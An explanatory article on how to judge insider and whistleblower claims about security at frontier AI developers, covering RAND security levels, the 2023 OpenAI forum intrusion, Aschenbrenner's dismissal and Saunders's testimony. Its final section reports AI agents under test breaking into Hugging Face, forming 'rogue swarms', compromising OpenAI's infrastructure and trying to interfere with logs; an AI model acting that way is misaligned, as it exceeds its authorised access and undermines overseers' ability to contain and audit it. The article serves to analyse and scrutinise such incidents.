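# Insider and whistleblower claims about security at frontier AI developers

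## What AI developers have to protect and what their employees can see

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, current and former employees of these companies, most of them from OpenAI, have said that their employers could not protect models and research secrets from thieves or foreign governments. Some put their names to letters or testimony, while others spoke anonymously. Any such statement is an insider account. An insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower, though legal protection depends on the statute.

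Outsiders find insiders' accounts of security hard to judge because the company holds the records that would settle most of them, and the insider has usually seen only one part of its defences. It helps to know what a developer has to protect, and from whom, before asking what a particular insider could have seen.

### What a thief could take

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, sorted the trade secrets of AI development into trained models, algorithms, data and hardware. Helen Toner heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

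A trained model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who copies the file has the model without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. The thief can also modify the model and run it without the developer's restrictions.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for designing and training models, including the architecture, the sequence of training steps and practical know-how. They matter because better methods save computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method is not a finished model, so it has little use for someone without the chips,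 data and engineers to apply it. For a well-equipped rival, it may be more valuable than any single model because it can improve every later one.

Training data includes text scraped from the internet and expensive material such as examples and ratings that people wrote for training. Chip designs are the most sensitive hardware secret, but a thief can do little with them without access to an advanced chip factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those.

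Each of these has leaked at least once. Toner cites the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, in which an attacker took details of the company's methods from internal communication channels. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many about its AI chips, while he worked there. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to the leading developers. Toner's list contains no theft of weights, but RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently. It cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

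### Why a sentence is harder to guard than a file

The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, and their size can help defenders protect them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described limits on how fast data may leave the systems that hold the model's weights. An intruder who gets past the other defences still has to copy the weights out, and the security team has a chance to notice and block such a large transfer. Anthropic called these limits preliminary. It also requires two people to authorise access to the weights.

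How hard information is to steal depends heavily on its size. To illustrate with round numbers, a four-terabyte file would take about a year to copy out over a network at one megabit per second. A 200-character sentence would take less than two thousandths of a second, and a thief could memorize it instead of using the network.

Toner notes that an algorithmic secret is often only a few sentences long, perhaps one, and that an attacker could find it in an internal document or a chat message. Researchers also carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers. The important secrets are just as short. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 RAND study pointed out that the idea behind the transformer, the architecture most current language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

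Ideas are also harder to protect than weights because more employees need to know them. RAND observed in 2024 that many staff must know a model's architecture to do their work, whereas most people who use the weights never need to read the file. A company can therefore put the weights behind software that lets staff run the model without copying it, but it cannot do the same with an idea that fifty engineers have to apply. The remaining option is to divide the knowledge so that each person holds only a part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting secrets, but it can slow research, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects.

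The claim "OpenAI's security was weak" is too vague to check without knowing which assets it refers to. A company might guard its model weights well but its research notes badly, and an insider who correctly judged the notes to be poorly protected could wrongly assume the same of the weights.

### The RAND security levels

How secure a developer is also depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report set out five levels of protection for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each tied to a class of attacker with a rough budget. The 2026 study used the same classes of attacker and set out a parallel set of measures for algorithmic secrets.

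| Level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker can put into one operation | Examples of what RAND adds at this level to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
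| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Formal compartments, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Two-person access, shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Vetted staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

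SL3 is the first level on the scale to address insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or damages what the company protects. A company could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have no reliable defence against its own staff. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

The top level is also worded more weakly than the others. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" the attackers in question, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. The definitions rest on expert judgement, including interviews with 32 specialists, who agreed much more about ordinary criminals than about states. RAND offered its lists of measures as a guide and not a standard for compliance. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in May 2026, is an attempt to turn the top level into requirements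 for data centres.

The scale mainly helps someone judging an insider account make vague words precise. "We could not have stopped China" means roughly that the company was below SL4, or below SL5 if the speaker has a top-priority operation in mind. "Any employee could have walked out with it" means that the company was below SL3, which is a more serious charge because the attacker needs no state backing. The speaker should also say which asset they mean. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2.

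### What each employee can observe

Researchers know what their own accounts can open and what colleagues write in shared chat channels. OpenAI employees could apparently see a lot. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the company's practices describe a single repository that held most of its code. They say anyone with access to the code could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights.

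The two accounts are compatible. Researchers can testify to what they could open, but they know little about the protections on material they never tried to reach or never knew about. They can also see less than they used to. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun "tenting" its projects, so that only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data or join discussions about it. Honest researchers from different teams or different years may therefore give very different accounts of the same company.

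Security engineers can read the logs that record who opened which file, and they know which security flaws the company has found but not yet fixed. They may know little about what the research is worth or why executives put off a fix. Their logs also cover only what happens on the company's systems, so they would not record an employee explaining a training method to a friend over dinner.

Executives and board members work largely from incident reports and summaries written by others. They know the budget, the competing priorities and the reasons for a decision, which an engineer who sent a warning may never learn. They often have to ask whether a particular defect is still open. They may also tell the public less than they know. Toner sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, yet her testimony cites a New York Times article for that year's intrusion, and readers cannot tell whether she knew more but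 was not free to say it.

Almost nobody sees all of this, and hardly anyone can say with confidence whether a foreign state has already broken in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the investigations that Google's security company Mandiant carried out in 2025. The median intrusion went undiscovered for 14 days. For espionage, and for North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. Attackers who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer see how the attack began or reconstruct all of it.

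Organisations often learn from someone else that they have been hacked. According to Mandiant, they found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of the 2025 cases. An outside body alerted them in 34 per cent, and in the other 14 per cent the attackers announced themselves, which is typical of extortion but not of espionage. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody found. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

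This uncertainty weakens confident statements by both employees and companies. An employee who says that China must already have the secrets is nearly always inferring this from a security weakness, not reporting a theft. A company that says it has found no sign of a breach tells the public little unless it also says where it looked and how far back its records go.

### Four kinds of claim

Insider accounts tend to combine several allegations, and headlines blur the distinctions further. Separating the allegations is useful because evidence for one may not support another.

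The most limited allegation is that a weakness existed. A dated permissions list, configuration file or demonstration can establish this. The claim about OpenAI's shared repository is of this type. If true, it shows that an attacker with one employee's account could have read a great deal, but not that any attacker did.

A claim that an incident happened means that someone exploited a weakness or tried to. Supporting it takes evidence such as logs, a forensic report, stolen material that turns up elsewhere, or a prosecution. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and the charging document included stills from a surveillance camera. Most incident claims have far less evidence behind them, but a charge does not prove that the engineer planted the device, and even a planted device may not have captured any secrets.

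An allegation that management ignored a warning concerns both what managers knew and what they decided. The warning's text, date and recipients are evidence only of what they knew. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Singapore paper, relies on emails in which two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The reporters saw the emails, so it is hard to doubt that the employees sent them. Showing that the executives ignored them would require a record of what the executives did next and why, because managers who weigh a warning and decide to press on have not ignored it, even if they decided badly. The emails also dealt largely with monitoring models under test, which is a different problem from preventing theft.

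A speaker may also claim that the company punished them for speaking. The useful evidence is the sequence of events, the company's stated reason, and how it treated others who broke the same rule without criticising anyone. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) gives the company's side of one such case. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that the three researchers dispute this account. Resolving the dispute will not show whether OpenAI's security was good, because a company can dismiss someone whose warning was correct, whether in retaliation or for a real breach of the rules.

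### The order of judging a claim

Each step builds on the one before, and the early ones take little effort. Many claims turn out to be too vague to take past the second step.

1. Separate what the speaker and the company agree on from what they dispute.
2. Restate the allegation so that it could turn out false: which asset, which weakness, which attacker, at what date.
3. If the source is anonymous, ask what role the person held, what that role could observe, and whether several sources are really independent or repeat one another.
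4. With a press report, find out which parts rest on documents that the reporters saw and which on recollection.
5. Consider what the speaker stands to gain or lose, including money, reputation, and any non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a departing employee to criticise the company.
6. Read the company's reply for what it denies, what it concedes and what it passes over.
7. Look for corroboration, meaning evidence that does not derive from the speaker, such as court records, known intrusions and outside ratings of the companies' security.
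8. Check how courts and regulators have treated internal warnings of the same type.
9. Decide how far to change one's mind. The measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.
10. Establish who has the power to demand the missing records, and what the law allows an insider to tell them.
11. Name the record, test or interview that would settle the matter.

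## What is agreed and what is disputed about the 2023 OpenAI intrusion and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned the board that the company's security was poor. There is good evidence for these events. Press accounts tend to say that the breach led to the warning and the warning led to the dismissal, but the evidence for those links is mostly Aschenbrenner's word, and this breach may not have prompted his warning.

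### The intrusion

The public learned of the intrusion from the New York Times in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran the full article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Its account comes from two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive. They said the hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI.

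On this account, the hacker took algorithmic secrets, or at least conversations about them, but no model weights. That is only partly reassuring, because a chat message can contain a valuable method. The five people in AsiaOne's article about the shared code repository said OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the chat service Slack. No public account lists the messages the hacker read, so outsiders cannot estimate their value.

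Executives told the board about the intrusion, and told employees at a company-wide meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. According to the two sources, they kept it from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. But some employees feared that China could steal the company's technology in the same way, and they began to ask how seriously OpenAI took security.

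The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual is the weakest part of this account. The article does not explain what they based it on, and by not calling the FBI they gave up one way to check it. They may have been right, but a private individual can also sell or give away what they have taken.

It would help to know how the two sources learned what they told the Times. Since the executives described the incident to the staff, an employee could truthfully claim to be familiar with it after attending one presentation. If both sources learned of it that way, the reassuring details came from the executives, and the sources' agreement adds very little. A source who had read the forensic report would be much better evidence.

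OpenAI has confirmed on the record that there was an incident and that its board knew of it. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, quotes an email in which a spokesperson wrote that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees in 2023. The email does not cover what the hacker took, who the hacker was or why the company did not go to the FBI. The Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement when it published its article on the intrusion, as it disclosed, but OpenAI's confirmation means that readers do not have to trust the newspaper to accept that the intrusion happened.

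### The memo and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He gave his side in June 2024 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview of more than four hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who introduced him as a friend. The transcript is a good record of what Aschenbrenner claims, but Patel did not test those claims very hard.

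By Aschenbrenner's account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior people, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, what he called a major security incident led him to send the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy about this. Apparently the board had been pressing them about security.

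The human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says someone from the department told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party spying was racist and that the memo was unconstructive. No one else has publicly described that conversation. Aschenbrenner admits that he probably wasn't at his "most diplomatic", so people at the company may remember the warning as being about his manner. If the warning was in writing, it would normally include the reason.

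The leak allegation concerned a different document from 2023, not the memo. In it, Aschenbrenner set out ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. He sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He says he first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to some internal slides did not work for people outside the company.

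Aschenbrenner says that when he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because the superalignment team had already announced a four-year planning horizon. He also says that OpenAI staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time.

The four-year horizon was indeed public. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's rules allowed employees to share an internal planning document outside the company, even an edited one, and whether the company had tolerated this from others. Aschenbrenner says he discussed the dismissal with a few dozen former colleagues and all of them thought it was insane. But they were reacting to his version, and their reaction is better evidence of the company's customs than of the document's contents.

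Aschenbrenner says his dismissal ended a wider inquiry. A company lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, the right level of security for AGI and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who had not signed a letter calling on the board to resign. OpenAI then searched his digital records and found that he had shared the document. It also complained that he had not been forthcoming about who he had sent it to, and that he had told outside researchers he expected AGI to become a government project.

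Aschenbrenner says the people who dismissed him told him they did so, rather than give him another warning, because he had already received one over the security memo. By his account, the alleged leak was the main charge and the memo made the penalty heavier. The headline of Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* mentions only the memo, although the article also covers the allegedly leaked document. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

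The Information's initial report of the dismissal gave less detail than many later versions. Citing one person with knowledge of the situation, it said OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, but that it was not clear what they had leaked. By July 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) was citing The Information for the claim that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked to journalists. The only recipients he has described are the three researchers, and someone who believes he went to the press will judge the dismissal differently.

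The Information also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. This gives OpenAI's leaders another possible motive, unrelated to security. A manager angry about the memo, suspicious of Sutskever's allies and sincerely worried about leaks would have acted much like a manager with only one of these reasons. Izmailov's case could help to separate these motives. If it turned out that he had written no security memo and OpenAI fired him for sharing something equally minor, the company's explanation would look stronger.

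Some former colleagues have made another accusation against Aschenbrenner. Two people told Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, that at a holiday party they had heard him tell Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny this through representatives. Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the dismissal, so it bears only on how careful Aschenbrenner was with secrets.

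### One incident or two

Aschenbrenner's account depends on the order of events. He says he gave his warning in a memo before the major security incident and went to the board after it.

The Times treated the incident Aschenbrenner described as the forum intrusion. It reported that he had alluded to the breach on a podcast, and that he sent his memo to the board "after the breach". The intrusion happened early in 2023 and he sent the memo later that year, so the second statement is true even if the two were unrelated. Readers naturally inferred that one caused the other. Morris, writing the day after the story broke, stated that the breach "led" Aschenbrenner to send the memo.

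OpenAI's reply conflicts with this account. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's text, company spokesperson Liz Bourgeois objects to how Aschenbrenner has described OpenAI's security, particularly the incident in the article, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". Cyber Daily's *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (2024) quotes the same words. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a shorter version of the Times article, cuts the quotation before those words, so people who read only that text would not have seen the conflict.

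The accounts of when the intrusion happened conflict. If OpenAI dealt with it before Aschenbrenner arrived, the intrusion could not have happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo there.

The published accounts are vague about exactly when Aschenbrenner started at OpenAI. Goldman says only that he joined the newly launched superalignment team in 2023, some months after his previous employer, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in November 2022. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, though he could have started before then.

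A remark Aschenbrenner made about his shares narrows down when he joined OpenAI. He told Patel that the company dismissed him just before his "cliff", the date when a new employee first gains the right to keep some of their shares. This is usually one year after the employee starts. If OpenAI followed that practice, a dismissal in April 2024 means he started no earlier than April 2023, the month executives told staff about the intrusion. His remark therefore supports the company's order of events, though the events may have been only a few weeks apart.

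Aschenbrenner would then have written the memo in late April 2023 at the earliest, and an incident a few weeks later would have happened in May or later, but the hacker got into the forum early in the year.

The simplest way to reconcile these dates is to suppose there were two incidents. Aschenbrenner would have meant a later one, which OpenAI has not made public, and the Times would have matched his remark to the only breach its reporters knew about. Bourgeois's statement would then be accurate about the forum intrusion and would not contradict his claim. She did not say whether there were other incidents that year.

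Aschenbrenner may also have meant the forum intrusion and misremembered the order. If he wrote the memo in his first weeks at OpenAI and only then heard from colleagues about a recent break-in, he might a year later recall the break-in as having come second. The Times reporters may have asked him which incident he meant. OpenAI, which was in a position to know, also treats his incident and the one the Times reported as the same in its statement. But Aschenbrenner told Patel that the incident "occurred" after he wrote the memo and was his reason for going to the board, so a mistake about the order would be a mistake about the central point of his story.

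The transcript now also has a note, at the mention of the major security incident, saying that the item previously linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The note is undated and does not identify the item. If the link led to the Times article, the correction would come close to proving that there were two incidents. But it may have led to something else, since Patel published the interview a month before the Times story appeared. Anyone could look for an archived copy of the page from before the correction to find out where the link led.

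The dates make two incidents more likely than one, but not by enough to report a second breach as fact. If there were two, the anonymous sources in the Times corroborate only the forum intrusion, and the public knows only that one employee considered the later incident major. The memo would have come before a breach, but no one outside the company could tell whether the intruder used a weakness that the memo described. If there was only one, Aschenbrenner was criticising the company's security after a breach that it says it had already fixed. He could still have been right about the remaining weaknesses, but he could not cite the intrusion as proof that his warning had come true.

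### Each assertion and the record that would settle it

OpenAI should hold most of the records that would settle the open points, and several of them are probably no longer than a page.

| Assertion | Who makes it | Does anyone contradict it? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum in early 2023 | Two anonymous people, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser; OpenAI confirms an incident, in Jackson | No | The incident report, with a list of the messages that the hacker opened |
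| The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI | The same two people | No | Access logs for those systems from early 2023 |
| The hacker was a private individual with no known foreign ties | OpenAI executives, according to the two people | No, but no outside check is public | The forensic report and the evidence it gives for the hacker's identity |
| Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also informed the board | The two people; OpenAI confirms the year | No | Slides from the staff meeting and the board's minutes |
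| OpenAI did not tell the FBI | The two people | No | The company's legal file on the incident |
| Aschenbrenner sent board members a memo criticising security | Aschenbrenner, in Patel; the Times also reports it | No; OpenAI acknowledges that he raised concerns | The memo and the dated message that carried it |
| A major security incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo | Aschenbrenner | Yes, if he means the forum intrusion | OpenAI's list of security incidents for 2023, his starting date and the date of the memo |
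| Human resources warned him for going to the board and called his worry about Chinese spying racist | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI's statement to the Times does not mention it | The written warning and notes of the conversation |
| The document he sent to three researchers contained nothing confidential | Aschenbrenner | Yes; OpenAI treated it as a leak, by his own account | The version he sent and the confidentiality rules then in force |
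| OpenAI would have warned him again instead of firing him, had it not been for the memo | Aschenbrenner | Yes, OpenAI | The dismissal letter, notes of the meeting and the managers' messages about the decision |

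## Turning a public letter or testimony into a claim that can be tested

Aschenbrenner told his story in enough detail that dates could contradict it. Most insiders who speak publicly give far less detail. They sign a letter or read a short statement to a committee, which may make a security claim in a single sentence or not at all. A claim is worth checking only if one can describe a finding that would prove it false. In 2024, William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed a public letter that makes no such claim about security and gave Senate testimony that does.

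### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024 with 13 signatures. Eleven came from current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from one current and one former Google DeepMind employee. Seven people signed by name. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

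The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems, but have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees could share it, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone but the company. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower protections offered little help because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some also feared retaliation.

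They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by holding back money or shares that the employee has already earned.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
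4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one exists.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" contains almost nothing about security. It lists deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and the loss of control over autonomous AI as dangers. It mentions trade secrets only as something that employees who speak out should take care not to reveal. Its closest statement about security is that companies hold private information about "the adequacy of their protective measures". That phrase could cover anything from chatbot filters to server-room locks, so nothing an investigator might find on OpenAI's servers could contradict the statement.

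The 13 signatures are therefore no reason to think that OpenAI's model weights were easy to steal. They do support the case for better reporting channels. Reading the contracts is an easy way to test the letter's claims about confidentiality agreements. If contracts and fear keep employees quiet, as the letter suggests, the absence of public complaints about a company's security is weak evidence that its security is good.

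### Saunders's sentence in parts

William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) deals mostly with the dangers of artificial general intelligence and includes the June letter as an appendix. But Saunders also said that OpenAI had vulnerabilities for "long periods of time", and that he "or hundreds of other engineers" could have used them to "bypass access controls" and "steal" its best models, including GPT-4.

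This one sentence is better evidence about security than the whole letter, because it could turn out to be wrong in several ways.

| Part of the claim | Saunders's words | What the words leave open | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | "me or hundreds of other engineers" | Whether an ordinary account was enough, or the engineer needed special rights | Only a few administrators could have used the flaws |
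| How many | "hundreds" | Whether Saunders counted accounts or estimated | The flaws were open to 40 people |
| For how long | "long periods of time" | Weeks, months or years, and how many such periods | OpenAI closed each flaw within days |
| Which controls | "bypass access controls" | Which system had the flaws and how they worked | The flaws exposed research code but no models |
| Which model | "most advanced AI systems including GPT-4" | Which other models, and whether an engineer could have copied the weights or only run the model | An engineer could have run GPT-4 without permission but could not have copied it |

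OpenAI had GPT-4 in 2022, some months before releasing it in March 2023, and the June 2024 letter lists Saunders as a former employee. The part of his claim about GPT-4 must therefore fall between 2022 and June 2024. An investigator could test whether, for at least three consecutive months in that window, at least 200 OpenAI engineers who had no permission to copy GPT-4's weights could have used a flaw to copy the whole file out of the company's systems.

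Saunders did not choose those thresholds. Two hundred is the smallest number that "hundreds" can fairly mean, and three months is a guess at "long". Someone else might choose differently, but it is best to settle the numbers before seeing any records, because the records could bias a later decision about whether six weeks counts as "long".

Some parts of the claim matter more than others. If the true number of engineers was 150, Saunders exaggerated, but the weakness was still serious. The number matters because each extra engineer is another person who could become a thief or lose control of an account to one. Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer has an independent one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 1 per cent with ten engineers and about 26 per cent with 300.

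Saunders said that flaws would have let engineers "bypass" OpenAI's controls, not that the company had given hundreds of people permission to copy GPT-4. An accurate list showing that only a handful of people had permission to open the weights would therefore not contradict him. To refute him, OpenAI would have to show that the flaws did not exist, gave access only to something harmless, or did not last.

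To "steal" the weights, an engineer would have to reach the file and then get it out. An engineer who could open the weights might still have tripped an alarm when copying them, or run into a limit on how fast data could leave. Saunders's wording implies that neither would have stopped a thief, but he may have been thinking only about access to the file. If so, he could be right that engineers could get past the access controls, even if they could not have stolen the weights.

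### What Saunders left unsaid

Saunders did not say that anyone stole GPT-4 or that an outsider could have. An outsider who took over an engineer's account might have been able to use the same flaws, depending on how the flaws worked and what other defenses were in place. The hacker in the 2023 forum intrusion reportedly never reached the systems that hold the models. This could be because the route was closed or because the hacker did not find it, so the intrusion does not show whether an outsider could have stolen GPT-4.

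Saunders also did not claim that the weakness remained when he testified. He spoke of the time "when I was at OpenAI", and he had left at least three months earlier. OpenAI had announced a new model, o1, a few days before the hearing, and he could not have known at first hand how the company was guarding it. When he told the senators that he doubted OpenAI would be ready in time for artificial general intelligence, he was making a forecast.

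Apart from dates and systems, the most important thing Saunders leaves out is how he knew. He may have found a flaw himself, heard about it from a colleague or read an internal notice after the security team had fixed it. He would have good grounds for the claim in any of these cases, but in the last one the flaw would also be evidence that OpenAI had people looking for such problems and fixing them.

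Saunders also did not say whether anyone reported the flaws. If an engineer reported one and managers left it open for months, that would support his separate complaint that OpenAI's internal security "was not prioritized". If nobody reported it, managers may not have known, and Saunders would have to explain his own silence if he knew about it at the time. AsiaOne cites five people who say staff raised security concerns internally even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. That makes it more likely that managers had heard general complaints, but it does not show that anyone told them about these flaws.

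There are innocent reasons for the gaps. Saunders had a few minutes to speak, he may still have owed OpenAI confidentiality, and describing a flaw publicly can help attackers if the company has not fully fixed it. A witness could still give a month and say whether they reported the flaw. OpenAI's records of past flaws and account permissions could supply most of the other missing details.

News coverage of the hearing made the claim harder to isolate. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* quotes the sentence about GPT-4 accurately, but says Saunders accused OpenAI of neglecting "security" and illustrates this with his warning about tests for dangerous capabilities. Those tests are meant to find out what a model can do, not to prevent its theft. The Decoder is a German publication, and German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, which may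 explain why the article mixes the two. It also reports that David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, criticised cuts to "security teams" across the industry, which could mean the people who guard the servers or the people who test the models.

OpenAI's reply in that article has the same problem. The company said it had taken "no shortcuts in our safety process" and had tested extensively, but it was responding to a report that it had rushed the tests of a different model, GPT-4o. In that reply, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that engineers could have taken GPT-4.

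### Letters and testimony since 2024

Later public statements have added little to Saunders's claim, though many more people have signed them. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company over its nonprofit mission. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity". The judge refused the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before the court. Markov's opinion might make someone trust OpenAI's denials less, but it doesn't help establish which engineers could open which files.

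Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists the need to "develop security measures" among the reasons why society may need to buy time. This suggests that the signatories thought existing measures would not be enough for future systems. They did not say whose measures they meant or whom the measures should guard against, and Amodei and Pachocki are very unlikely to have signed an accusation against their own companies.

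The signatories' comments may contain more specific claims. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on the day the statement appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous and 70 had left a comment. An allegation in one of those comments would have only its writer's support, because the other signatories endorsed only the common text.

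Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they defended their conduct and asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors. They too made no claim about stolen models.

In her Senate testimony of April 2026, Toner made a testable claim about theft when she described the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. She specified the year, the place (the internal communication channels) and the type of asset (algorithmic secrets), so her claim is more precise than Saunders's. But it is second-hand, based on a New York Times report that relied on two anonymous sources. She adapted the testimony from one she had submitted to a House committee in May 2025, so even if the claim appears in both, those two people are still its only sources.

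In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed the June 2024 letter, told senators that there had been "multiple rogue swarms" of agents and that at least one had "seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Testing this claim would require knowing which systems the agents reached, when, and whether they could read or copy model weights. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so he did not see this himself, and he did not say in his five-minute statement how he knew.

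He was more specific about the investigation, saying that OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, look into only one of the incidents and had given it six days on site. METR could confirm or correct both numbers without revealing any secrets.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports figures for the Hugging Face attack that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave at the same hearing. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Someone with the logs could check these counts, although Painter also said that the agents had tried to interfere with logs. The figures bear on how well OpenAI could contain its own models. To use them as evidence that a thief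 could have taken the weights, one would have to show that the agents reached the weights, or that a person could have reached them by the same route.

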